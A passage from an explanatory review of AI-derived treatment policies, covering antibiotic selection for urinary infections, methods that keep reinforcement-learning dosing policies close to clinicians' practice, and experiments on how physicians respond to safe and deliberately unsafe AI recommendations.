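| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |
| Doctors' own prescriptions, shuffled at random | 12.2% | 33.6% |

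Boominathan and colleagues don't report how often their policies changed the doctor's choice of drug, but the policy with almost no second-line use must have changed it for at least a third of patients. That policy did better than the doctors on both aims. Giving everyone nitrofurantoin would also have done better on both, without machine learning, and would have changed 65.5% of prescriptions.

Using patient histories to choose drugs helped a little more. If ciprofloxacin went to a random 30.4% of patients and nitrofurantoin to the rest, 9.6% of treatments would be ineffective, compared with 8.9% for the learned policy with the same second-line use. So about 2.3 points of the 3-point improvement over doctors come from dropping trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and only 0.7 from matching drugs to patients. This small gain is consistent with the weakness of the prediction models. Given one infection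 that a drug would treat and one that it would not, they ranked the two correctly 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The doctors' choices were hardly better matched to resistance than the same prescriptions shuffled at random among patients. The doctors may have been weighing other factors, such as allergies, or may have had no good way to tell which infections were resistant.

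Kanjilal and colleagues chose a balance between the two extremes. Their algorithm prescribed second-line drugs to 11% of 3,629 test patients, 67% fewer than the doctors did. Of its choices, 9.8% were ineffective, 18% fewer than the doctors'. CIDRAP reports that the best possible use of the existing guidelines would have reduced ineffective choices to 10.7%, so most of this gain, too, was available without an algorithm.

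The algorithm moved 1,157 patients from a second-line drug to a first-line one and, judging by the published percentages, roughly 300 to 380 the other way. It also replaced an ineffective first-line drug with an effective one for 183 patients. The total switch rate was therefore about 45% or more, although second-line use fell by only about 22 percentage points.

Ineffective treatment roughly doubled among the 1,157 patients moved to narrower drugs. Laboratory results showed that the first-line drug would have failed for 91 of them, while the doctors' second-line drugs were ineffective for only about 40 patients in the whole test group. Ineffective treatment still fell overall because the algorithm did much better for everyone else. A woman who moves from ciprofloxacin to nitrofurantoin avoids some side effects and helps to slow resistance, but she has a somewhat higher risk that her first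 treatment won't work.

### Leaving some cases to the doctor

Doctors may ignore software that interrupts them too often, so Boominathan and colleagues also trained a version that could defer. They added "leave it to the doctor" as a fifth option, with its own score:

reward(*i*, defer) = reward(*i*, doctor's drug) + bonus

With a bonus of 0.05, the policy should intervene only where its expected score is more than 0.05 above the doctor's. A larger bonus means fewer interventions.

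| Cases left to the doctor | Fall in ineffective treatment, other cases | Fall in second-line use, other cases | Fall in ineffective treatment, all patients | Fall in second-line use, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.0 points | 20 points | 1.1 points | 11 points |
| 85% | 3.1 points | 29 points | 0.5 points | 4 points |

The last two columns multiply the reported falls by the share of cases the policy decided. When the policy decided 15% of cases instead of 55%, it kept about 40% of the total benefit with 27% of the interventions. It could therefore identify cases where its advice helped more than average, but a hospital that wanted most of the benefit would still have to accept many changes.

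Bertsimas and colleagues proposed this kind of limit for their prescriptive networks but reported no results for it. Here the benefit is easy to check because every patient has laboratory results for both the doctor's drug and the policy's drug.

### Why a large departure is less of a problem here

When a policy changes a patient's antibiotic, researchers can look up whether the infection resisted the new drug, whereas in the heart valve and sepsis studies they had to estimate the outcome of a changed treatment. They score the policy by counting the patients whose infection resisted the new drug, and all 3,941 test samples contribute whether the policy changes 5% or 65% of prescriptions. A doctor's unrecorded reasons for choosing a drug can't alter how the bacteria respond in the laboratory.

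The policy with almost no second-line use had about 1.2 points less ineffective treatment than the doctors, but sampling error could still account for that difference, because its 95% margin of error could be as wide as 1.5 points. The fall in second-line use from 33.6% to 0.9% is far too large to be due to chance.

Boominathan and colleagues call their setting a special case, much simpler than the usual one. They suggest that it could extend to cancers for which researchers implant a patient's tumour in mice and test several drugs on it, but no comparable test exists for vasopressor doses.

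### What the laboratory result leaves out

Laboratory tests show whether bacteria resist a drug, but they don't establish whether the patient will recover. Some patients recover on a drug that their infection resists, while others stay ill on one that should work. Studies of recovery need methods such as causal inference because records don't show how a patient would have fared on a drug they didn't receive. *Reassessing the management of uncomplicated urinary tract infection*, a later preprint by Jones, Shih and colleagues, including Sontag and Kanjilal, applies causal inference to past records.

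The score also ignores reasons a drug might be wrong for a particular patient. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is unsuitable for people allergic to sulfonamides, who made up about 10% of emergency patients in a later study, *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection* (Howard, Green and colleagues, 2026). Howard and colleagues also suggest removing nitrofurantoin from the options if the infection may have reached the kidneys. The Boston researchers excluded kidney infections by searching diagnosis names for "pyelo", according to ClinicalML, which could miss cases where a doctor suspected a kidney infection but recorded only a urinary infection. Ciprofloxacin may have been a sensible choice in those cases, but the score counts it as unnecessary second-line use.

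The analysis accounts for side effects only through the penalty for second-line drugs, which is the same for a healthy 25-year-old as for someone with damaged tendons. The data cover only women whose doctors sent a urine sample, prescribed exactly one of the four drugs and received results for all four. Doctors may test more often when they suspect resistance, so resistance could be less common among untested women.

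Resistance also changes over time. Between the training and test periods, resistance to ciprofloxacin rose from 5.3% to 6.4%, while resistance to nitrofurantoin barely changed. If every hospital switched to nitrofurantoin, more bacteria might become resistant to it. The records can't show how quickly this would happen, because they come from a period when doctors used nitrofurantoin for at most about a third of patients.

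### Later tests of AI-guided antibiotic choice

*Algorithm reduces use of riskier antibiotics for UTIs* (MIT News, 2020) reported that the Boston researchers saw a randomized trial as the ultimate proof and planned to run one. Much of the work since then has still compared algorithms with past prescriptions. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* (Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies in hospital patients. Only three had put a system into use, and none of those concerned urinary infections.

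Howard and colleagues' own algorithm considered more factors than the Boston ones. It chose among 13 antibiotics, weighing the chance of success against toxicity, the risk of a serious bowel infection and other features, using weights from a ranking exercise with 49 British clinicians. It also gave more weight to intravenous drugs for sicker patients. In a simulation on 336 emergency patients, it chose an effective drug in 83.6% of cases and the doctors in 79.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

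The difference in the type of drug was much larger. The algorithm chose an effective drug from the World Health Organization's preferred group, which is mostly narrower-spectrum, for 75.6% of patients, compared with 11.9% for the doctors. But 48% of the patients had no recorded diagnosis of urinary infection, so some doctors may have prescribed broad-spectrum drugs to treat something else. The main findings held in a subset of 112 patients with a recorded diagnosis and allergy information, so treatment of other conditions is less likely to explain the whole gap.

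Doctors have used a similar tool with outpatients. In *AI driven decision support reduces antibiotic mismatches and inappropriate use*, Shapiro Ben David, Romano and colleagues studied an order form that combines predicted resistance with guidelines. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care*, when doctors took the tool's recommendations, 8.9% of prescriptions did not match the infection, compared with 14.2% otherwise. Ciprofloxacin use was 6.4%, compared with 32.9%. Doctors may have followed the advice mainly in straightforward cases, which would make the tool look better than it is.

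Stronger evidence comes from INSPIRE, a trial that randomized 59 US hospitals, reported in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* by Gohil, Septimus and colleagues. The trial tested prompts that appeared only when a doctor ordered a broader antibiotic for a patient whose predicted risk of a resistant infection was below 10%. The risk model came from the records of 304,584 patients. Doctors could accept a narrower drug with one click or override the advice.

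Use of the broader drugs in the first three days fell by 17.4% relative to usual practice (95% confidence interval 11.2% to 23.2%). Length of stay and time to transfer to intensive care did not differ significantly. Hospitals in the prompt group also received extra education and feedback, so the software may not explain the whole reduction. The reduction is much smaller than the 67% in the Boston simulation, which involved different patients and drugs and assumed that doctors would follow every recommendation.

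One randomized trial, described in a review by Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues, suggests that acting on predicted resistance can save lives. A Taiwanese hospital randomized 1,600 patients infected with the bacterium *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, mostly in the lungs. In one group, software predicted resistance a day earlier than the standard test, and 11.5% of patients died within 14 days, compared with 15.1% under standard practice (*p* = 0.03). Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues rate the certainty of the overall evidence on mortality as low.

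University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center's *Application of a Prediction Model for Directing Antibiotic Use* describes a trial that was recruiting in April 2026 among women with urinary infections outside hospital, the group the Boston policies were built for. The planned enrolment is 47. At the Boston rates, five or six of these women would receive an ineffective drug under usual care, so the trial is far too small to detect an improvement of two or three percentage points.

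## Policies confined to treatments that clinicians commonly give

For most treatments, no laboratory test can show what a different choice would have done. Researchers therefore often restrict a policy to choices they can check against the records. Some methods limit how far the policy may depart from clinicians' decisions, and others limit which treatments it may use.

### Five ways to restrict a policy

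Suppose the records hold 200 similar intensive-care patients, whose doctors chose among four doses of a drug.

| Dose | Patients | Share of patients | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60% | 96 (80%) |
| B | 60 | 30% | 51 (85%) |
| C | 18 | 9% | 16 (89%) |
| D | 2 | 1% | 2 (100%) |

An unrestricted policy would give dose D to everyone because two patients survived on it.

Bertsimas and colleagues suggested, as one control on their networks, a cap on how many patients change treatment. The algorithm ranks patients by the estimated gain from switching and changes only those at the top. With a cap of 10%, it would move 20 patients from dose A to dose D, where the estimated gain is largest. The cap limits the number of patients at risk, but those patients may still all be given the switch with the least evidence.

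A penalty makes distance from recorded practice part of the training goal. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value of

objective = (1/*n*) × sum over patients of [estimated value(*i*, prescribed) − *λ* × distance(*i*, prescribed)]

The weight *λ* is the estimated value the policy must gain to justify one more unit of distance. At zero the policy is unrestricted, and at very high values it stays as close to the clinicians as it can. The distance can be any of the measures described earlier. For example, it could be the KL divergence, which is ln(1/share) for a policy that names a single dose. If value is the survival percentage, the policy then prescribes D for *λ* below about 4.4, B for *λ* between about 4.4 and 7.2, and A for higher *λ*. A small change in the weight can therefore switch every patient to a different dose, so researchers should report results for a range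 of weights.

Wanjari measures how far each recorded decision is from the rest of the data by averaging its distance to the ten most similar decisions, comparing both the patient's measurements and the dose. The 30% of decisions with the closest neighbours incur no penalty, and the others lose more reward the farther they are from their neighbours. A common dose given to an unusual patient therefore loses reward too. This may help explain why Wanjari's penalised policy agreed with clinicians less often overall than the standard one.

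The remaining methods build on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates a value for each treatment in each patient state and prescribes the treatment with the highest value. Each value accounts for what is likely to follow, so it depends on the best value at the next step. An inflated estimate, such as 100% survival for dose D, therefore also raises the value of earlier decisions that lead to the state where it occurs.

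Batch-constrained Q-learning excludes rarely recorded treatments, both when it chooses a treatment and when it estimates the value of later ones. A common version excludes any treatment whose share is below 30% of the most common treatment's share. Here the cut-off is 18%, so only A and B remain, and the policy prescribes B.

Conservative Q-learning discourages rarely given treatments without banning them. During training, it lowers the values of all treatments, especially the highest, and raises a treatment's value again each time that treatment appears in the records. Only two of the 200 patients received dose D, so its value tends to fall furthest. Researchers choose how strongly the method lowers values, and if the setting is too weak, the policy can still choose D. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this method may still give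 high values to treatments with little support in the records, and describes a version with an additional safeguard.

SPIBB ("safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping") follows the clinicians' policy for treatments with few recorded cases. Researchers set a minimum number of cases. Any treatment below the minimum keeps the probability with which clinicians gave it, and the remaining probability goes to the best of the other treatments. With a minimum of 10 cases, the policy would give D to 1% of patients, as clinicians did, and C to 99%. With a minimum of 20, it would give D to 1%, C to 9% and B to 90%. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that can also drop a rare treatment that looks bad, but can't give a rare treatment more often than clinicians did.

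*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) proves that, with high probability, such a policy is at most a calculable amount worse than the policy it started from. The original method requires the exact probability that the starting policy chooses each treatment, which is unknown for clinicians. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the proof to probabilities estimated from data. Both proofs assume that the recorded patient state contains everything relevant, so neither guarantee covers confounding by unrecorded factors.

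Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues used this kind of fallback in their compromise policy for children on ECMO. They sorted the hourly data into 100 groups of similar patient states and let the policy choose freely only among actions that clinicians had taken at least a set number of times in that group.

| Policy | Disagreement with clinicians | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 68% | −0.18 |
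| Minimum of 5 cases | 20% | −3.04 |
| Minimum of 10 cases | 11% | −3.56 |
| Minimum of 15 cases | 9% | −3.56 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 6% | −4.32 |

With a minimum of five, the policy kept about 31% of the unrestricted policy's estimated advantage over imitation. Some of the lost advantage was probably never real, because the unrestricted estimate relies most on actions with little data.

The higher minimums leave little room for change. The 78 children had an average of 80 hours of data each, and the researchers trained on two-thirds of the children at a time, so an average group holds about 42 hours. An action reaches a minimum of 15 only if clinicians took it in more than a third of those hours, and they probably seldom adjusted a setting that often. The method also counts hours instead of patients, so all five cases of an action could come from one child.

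### A policy built from the most common treatments

Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, propose a simpler approach. They fit a decision tree that predicts which treatment clinicians will choose. Each end point of the tree is a group of patients whom clinicians treated in similar ways, and the policy uses only the *k* most common treatments in that group. For these treatments,

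policy(*t*) = clinicians(*t*) / sum of clinicians' probabilities for the *k* most common treatments

and for all others the probability is zero. In the example of 200 patients, a policy with *k* = 1 gives everyone dose A. With *k* = 2, it gives A with a probability of 67% and B with 33%, and in practice the doctor would choose between them. Neither policy uses the survival figures. An outcome-guided version picks the treatment with the best average outcome among the *k* most common, which is B for *k* = 2 and C for *k* = 3.

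In the paper's 2025 preprint, Matsson and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first contains 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammation of the joints, who were starting their first advanced drug. Doctors chose among eight types of treatment, usually at about four visits over two years. The value is 10 minus the patient's disease activity score at the next visit, averaged over visits. A score of 10 separates low from moderate disease activity, so a positive value means low activity on average.

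The second dataset contains 11,482 sepsis patients, with up to 24 hours of data in four-hour steps and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death. The table shows results estimated by weighted importance sampling and averaged over 50 random splits of each dataset.

| Policy | Arthritis value | Arthritis effective sample size | Sepsis value | Sepsis effective sample size |
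|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Two most common | 0.0 | 566 | 74.6 | 278 |
| Three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among two most common | 1.2 | 19 | 80.7 | 16 |
| Best outcome among three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Q-learning | 0.0 | 3 | 86.0 | 14 |
| Deep Q-learning (neural network) | 0.0 | 5 | 89.3 | 2 |
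| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 | 7 | 83.0 | 19 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 | 6 | 67.3 | 7 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1 | 97.9 | 2 |

Always giving the most common treatment had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' decisions in both datasets. In arthritis, average disease activity would fall from 11.1 to 9.3. In sepsis, survival would rise from about 86% to 87%. However, the middle half of the 50 estimates of the sepsis policy's value ranged from 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the clinicians' value of 71.6.

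As *k* increases, the policy becomes more like the clinicians' and the effective sample size rises. In arthritis, the estimated gain also shrinks, because a policy that allows all eight treatments is the clinicians' own. In sepsis, the estimated value rose slightly between *k* = 1 and *k* = 3, and the effective sample size grew tenfold. The estimates varied much less for *k* = 3 than for *k* = 1, with the middle half falling between 73.7 and 76.6.

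Random treatment has the highest estimated value for sepsis in the table, which would mean that 99% of patients survive. Someone choosing a policy by estimated value alone would therefore choose random dosing, even though the estimate is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients.

Batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning did not solve this problem, although they were designed to stay near the data. Their effective sample sizes for sepsis were 19 and 7, compared with 14 for ordinary Q-learning. Restricting a policy at each step can still leave too few patients who match it throughout their stay. Even if a policy always picked a dose that 55% of doctors chose, only 64 of the 2,297 patients in the sepsis test set would match it at all six steps.

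A treatment can also rank among the most common even though few patients receive it. When the outcome-guided policy chose between the two most common arthritis treatments, the effective sample size fell from 406 to 19. Arthritis patients usually stay on their current drug, and in one large part of the tree the chance of a switch was generally below 7%, so the second most common treatment there can be one that only a few per cent of patients received. Limiting the policy to treatments given to a minimum share of patients would prevent this better than limiting it to the few highest-ranked treatments.

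It is less clear why the most common treatment should beat the clinicians' decisions. Doctors' less common choices may have been worse for patients. Or doctors may have made those choices for patients who were doing badly in ways the records miss, such as someone whose joints still hurt despite good test results. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge such confounding is possible, but one of their results suggests it isn't the whole explanation, at least in arthritis. When they raised the policy's probability of switching drugs by up to 50 percentage points, estimated disease activity fell further for most values of *k*, though the estimates became much noisier.

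The effective sample sizes probably make the common-treatment policies look better supported than they are. The policy's probabilities and the clinicians' probabilities come from the same decision tree, so errors in the tree largely cancel in the patients' weights and don't reduce the effective sample size.

### A language model that proposes clinicians' doses

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, a November 2026 preprint, keeps a policy near practice by using one model to propose treatments and another to choose among them. A language model trained to imitate clinicians reads a patient's measurements and assigns a probability to each of the 25 dose combinations. The system draws eight proposals at random according to these probabilities. A separate model, the critic, trained on patient outcomes, makes two estimates of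 each combination's long-term value. It sets aside proposals whose two estimates disagree strongly, unless that would leave none, and picks the highest-valued proposal that remains.

The number of proposals, *N*, limits how far the critic can move the policy from the language model's imitation of clinicians. Measured by KL divergence,

distance from the imitation ≤ ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

The limit is zero with one proposal, 0.64 with four and 1.20 with eight. In the example of 200 patients, suppose the language model reproduces the doctors' shares exactly and the critic ranks D highest, then C, then B. With eight proposals, D comes up at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁸, or 8%, so the policy prescribes D to 8% of patients. It prescribes C to 49%, B to 41% and A to 2%. The limit prevents the policy from giving D to everyone, but the policy still rarely prescribes A, the doctors'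 usual dose.

On 500 held-out patients from the Boston records, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Values range from −1 (everyone dies) to +1 (everyone survives) and are discounted by 1% for each four-hour step after the first. For stays of average length, a value of 0.881 would mean that about 98% of patients survived, whereas 85% of these patients did.

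As with the AI Clinician, the estimate is probably far too high and rests on little evidence. The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight. The confidence interval is narrow partly because it doesn't account for how much the results would change if the researchers retrained their models. An estimate from an outcome model alone also favoured the policy, but by only about half as much (0.685 against 0.567).

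Limiting the critic to proposals kept the policy closer to the records. When the critic could choose among all 25 combinations, the outcome model gave nearly the same value (0.684), but the researchers had to cap 92% of the ratios between the policy's and the clinicians' probabilities, compared with 47% when the critic chose among eight proposals. They found a similar benefit when an ordinary neural network made the proposals, so the estimated gain doesn't depend on using a language model. The language model's advantage is that it works with named clinical measurements. A second language model explains each choice only after the system has fixed the dose, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the treatment.

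Even the neural network trained only to copy clinicians was hard to evaluate, with an effective sample size of 2.5 out of 500. The researchers had fitted it separately from the model that estimated how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment, and small differences between the two models multiplied over a patient's stay. Matsson and colleagues avoided this by using one tree for both purposes.

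The researchers tested the policy on 571 patients at a second hospital, in Beijing, and considered only vasopressors. They also blended the policy with the clinicians' estimated probabilities to prevent extreme weights. The estimated advantage shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so it could be zero.

### What rare treatments might be worth

The ICU-Sepsis benchmark, the simulated environment described earlier, treats a dose combination as rare if clinicians gave it 20 times or fewer in a given patient state. Alif and colleagues calculate an interval rather than a single figure for each policy's survival rate in the benchmark.

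The low end comes from the benchmark's harsh rule, under which rare treatments are fatal, and the high end from its default rule, under which they work like the average of the common ones. The true value can't be below the low end, but it stays at or below the high end only if rare treatments have "no hidden benefit". That means that using a rare treatment once and then continuing with the policy is no better than using that average. Without this assumption, a rare treatment might save every patient who gets it, which gives a more cautious upper limit:

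upper limit without the assumption = low end + probability of using a rare treatment during a stay

| Policy | Stays with at least one rare treatment | Low end | High end with no hidden benefit | Upper limit without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, rare treatments masked | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
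| Same method, unmasked | 13% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Conservative Q-learning, unmasked | 4% | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Clinicians | 48% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 99% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

The clinicians' interval is wide because their policy uses a rare treatment in nearly half of all stays. This can happen without recklessness, because clinicians who choose a rare treatment 6% of the time have a 46% chance of doing so at least once in ten steps. A policy can therefore avoid rare treatments without resembling the clinicians. If it never used one, it would differ from them in about half of all stays. It could also disagree with most clinicians at every step by always choosing the third most common dose.

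Masking stops a policy from choosing rare treatments, so the policy has a single value however researchers fill the gaps. The masked version of batch-constrained Q-learning scores 0.803, while the unmasked version scores from 0.705 to 0.802. Alif and colleagues count one policy as certain to beat another if its lowest possible score is above the other's highest. By this test, the masked version beats the unmasked one, but only narrowly and only if rare treatments have no hidden benefit. Without that assumption, the unmasked version could reach 0.838. The masked version also beats the clinicians under the assumption, but without it, no policy in the comparison is certain to beat the clinicians or even random treatment.

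The records can't confirm the assumption, so Alif and colleagues calculated how wrong it would have to be to overturn each result. Half of the comparisons that depended on the assumption would no longer be certain if rare treatments had about 9% of their largest possible benefit. For the unmasked policy, 10% of the largest possible benefit would raise survival by only 0.4 percentage points.

They also tested the method in simulations where they knew the right answers. In a sepsis simulator with exact data on common treatments, none of the 152,237 comparisons marked as certain was wrong. When they instead estimated the effects of common treatments from simulated hospital records, as a real benchmark must, about 11% were wrong. In another simulation, they deliberately made rare treatments better than common ones, and 68% of the comparisons that relied on the assumption were wrong.

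### Restriction and bad habits

That last simulation resembles a hospital where nearly every doctor overlooks a treatment that works. A policy confined to common treatments would never recommend that treatment. The ICU-Sepsis benchmark can't be used to measure how much this harms patients, because under both of its rules the best policy needs only common treatments. The restriction therefore doesn't lower the best achievable result in the benchmark, whatever rare treatments would do for real patients.

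Copying the majority can also make a poor practice more common. In the sepsis records that Festor and colleagues examined, clinicians left very low blood pressure essentially untreated more than half the time. If a decision tree put those cases in one group, a policy that always chose the most common option would leave all of them untreated. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues warn that their policies may reproduce biases in past practice.

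Matsson and colleagues accept that their policies may not be the best that the data could yield, but argue that "what cannot be evaluated has limited practical value" and that a policy based on the most common treatments draws on the experience of many doctors. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, adds that standardising frequent treatments may reduce unwarranted variation between doctors. Relying on many doctors' experience works when they make different mistakes, because the majority choice filters these out, but it fails when most doctors make the same mistake.

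Standardising treatment would also remove the variation between doctors that lets researchers use later records to compare treatments. A policy that allows the two or three most common treatments preserves some of that variation.

Researchers can still study treatments that a policy isn't allowed to prescribe. In the example of 200 patients, two survivors are a poor reason to give everyone dose D, but they could be a reason to test it in a trial if doctors first judged it safe enough. Alif and colleagues point out that a treatment isn't unsafe just because doctors rarely gave it.

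Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, restrict treatments by estimated harm instead of by how often clinicians give them. Their method gives the doctor several options at each decision and guarantees that any series of choices among them keeps the loss below a chosen limit under every model considered plausible. They simulated treatment for high blood pressure in 32.0 million US adults who had more than one acceptable option. With a maximum loss of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days of healthy life, the method could offer alternatives to 93.6% of them. The worst choices among the options led to an average loss of 0.0067 quality-adjusted life-years, or about two and a half days.

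An uncommon treatment can appear on such a menu if the models predict it will work about as well as the best one. The guarantee holds only if one of the plausible models is accurate. The uncertainty in this case concerned patients' future blood pressure and cholesterol. Large randomized trials have measured the effects of blood pressure drugs, which makes such models easier to trust. For vasopressor doses in sepsis, researchers would have to build the models largely from the same hospital records whose gaps led them to restrict policies.

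## What physicians do with recommendations that differ from their own plan

Another reason to keep a policy close to recorded practice is the belief that physicians would refuse to follow one that departs far from it. Bertsimas and colleagues use distance from recorded treatment to check whether prescriptions are realistic. But acceptance can mean three things: whether physicians follow advice, whether they follow it less when it differs more from their own plan, and whether following it helps patients.

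Several experiments have used simulated decisions to measure whether physicians follow AI advice on treating sepsis. They have done little to isolate the effect of how far the advice differs from the physician's own plan. The main evidence on whether the advice helps comes from an October 2026 experiment that scored decisions by expert opinion, because no real patient received the treatments.

### Advice changes decisions, but not always towards the advice

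In two experiments published in 2023, doctors saw the AI Clinician's recommendations for sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose hourly doses for patients drawn from 24 scenarios. Each doctor saw some patients without advice, some with a chart of other doctors' doses, some with the AI's doses, and some with the AI's doses plus an explanation. The table shows how much their doses differed from those of doctors who saw the same patients without advice.

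| Information shown | Difference in fluid dose | Difference in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 mL/h | 0.04 µg/kg/min |
| AI's doses | 90 mL/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 mL/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |

Only the differences with AI advice were statistically significant. The explanation, which listed the five measurements that best matched the patient to the AI's group of similar patients, made no noticeable difference to doses. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the advice more closely than other doctors did.

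Like the mean absolute difference, these figures ignore direction, so they do not show how far doctors moved towards the AI's doses.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* recorded 24 clinicians thinking aloud about four patients, with AI advice for three of the patients. The researchers picked moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what past clinicians had most often done. Participants chose whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged each of two treatments. Their choices matched the AI's for both treatments 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they did not.

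In two of the four cases, the AI's recommendation was the same as what most senior doctors in the study chose without advice. This may help explain why the rate seems high for advice chosen to be unusual. A recommendation can therefore differ from the recorded treatment and still match the plan of the doctor who reads it.

Seven clinicians ignored the AI in every case, and two accepted at least part of its advice every time. Three either accepted each recommendation in full or rejected it. The other twelve "negotiated", for example by starting the recommended vasopressor but adding fluid, or by agreeing with a plan but waiting an hour or two to carry it out. These twelve made 36 decisions with AI advice, and in 14 of them they followed the AI on one treatment but not the other. A measure that requires both treatments to match would count all 14 as rejections.

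Clinicians rejected advice not only because of how far it differed from their own plan. Eight expected the AI to follow the guideline sequence of fluids before vasopressors. Eleven wanted information that the AI lacked, such as a bedside ultrasound. Some objected to the doses, because the AI's middle fluid level was only 75 mL over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". That level came from how the AI's developers grouped recorded doses, so clinicians may have rejected some advice because of this technical choice. Clinicians were more willing to accept an unexpected recommendation when the patient seemed stable.

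### Deliberately unsafe suggestions

A high acceptance rate would be dangerous if physicians also accepted unsafe recommendations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward. A mannequin served as the patient and a researcher played the nurse. Each physician treated six patients, choosing doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers invented all the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe by setting extremely high or low doses.

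Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, compared with 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Physicians had already asked for a senior opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, so some of these requests may have had nothing to do with the AI. If the requests are not counted as rejections, physicians would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead. Two junior physicians who had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation changed their minds when the nurse argued for it.

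Extreme doses are probably the easiest errors to spot. In *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on diagnosis, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) found that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

Explanations did not clearly help physicians recognise unsafe doses. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of 19 physicians in the same simulation. The physicians looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations.

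### Does a larger gap reduce influence?

Psychologists measure influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final choice − initial choice) / (advice − initial choice)

A doctor who plans to give 100 mL, reads a recommendation of 200 mL and gives 130 mL has moved 30% of the way to the recommendation, a weight of advice of 0.3. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that experiments measuring this weight typically find an average of 0.3.

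Research outside intensive care partly supports the idea that people discount advice that differs greatly from their own opinion. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* cites early studies in which people gave advice steadily less weight the more it differed from their opinion, perhaps because they reject very different opinions without reconsidering. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, however, reports that people gave human advice the most weight when it was moderately different from their own opinion. It also cites a laboratory task in which people were more likely to follow an AI whose estimates were close to theirs.

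A doctor can give advice less weight and still change the treatment more, if the advice is further from their own plan. A doctor who gives a weight of 0.4 to advice 50 mL away from their plan changes the dose by 20 mL. With a weight of 0.2 and advice 200 mL away, the change is 40 mL.

Festor and colleagues suggest that unsafe advice had less influence in their simulation because it was further from what physicians usually do. Their results for the two drugs differ. In the table, the remaining distances come from the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data, and the changes come from all 38.

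| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid dose | 80 mL/h | 40 mL/h |
| Remaining distance from AI's fluid dose | 171 mL/h | 155 mL/h |
| Change in vasopressor dose | 0.01 µg/kg/min | 0.08 µg/kg/min |
| Remaining distance from AI's vasopressor dose | 0.04 µg/kg/min | 0.30 µg/kg/min |

Unsafe vasopressor advice was much further from physicians' own doses than safe advice was, and it changed those doses more. If all the changes were towards the AI's doses, physicians closed about a fifth of the gap between their vasopressor doses and the AI's, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. On the same assumption, they closed about a third of the gap for fluids with safe advice and a fifth with unsafe advice. These figures are rough, but Festor and colleagues also found no significant difference in the weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations.

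The simulation therefore provides little evidence that doctors disregard advice that is far from their own plans. It cannot separate the effect of distance from that of danger, because the unsafe recommendations were also further from usual practice. A better test would randomly vary how far the recommendation is from each doctor's initial plan, using only doses that experts considered acceptable.

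### Advice that was less reliable in complex cases

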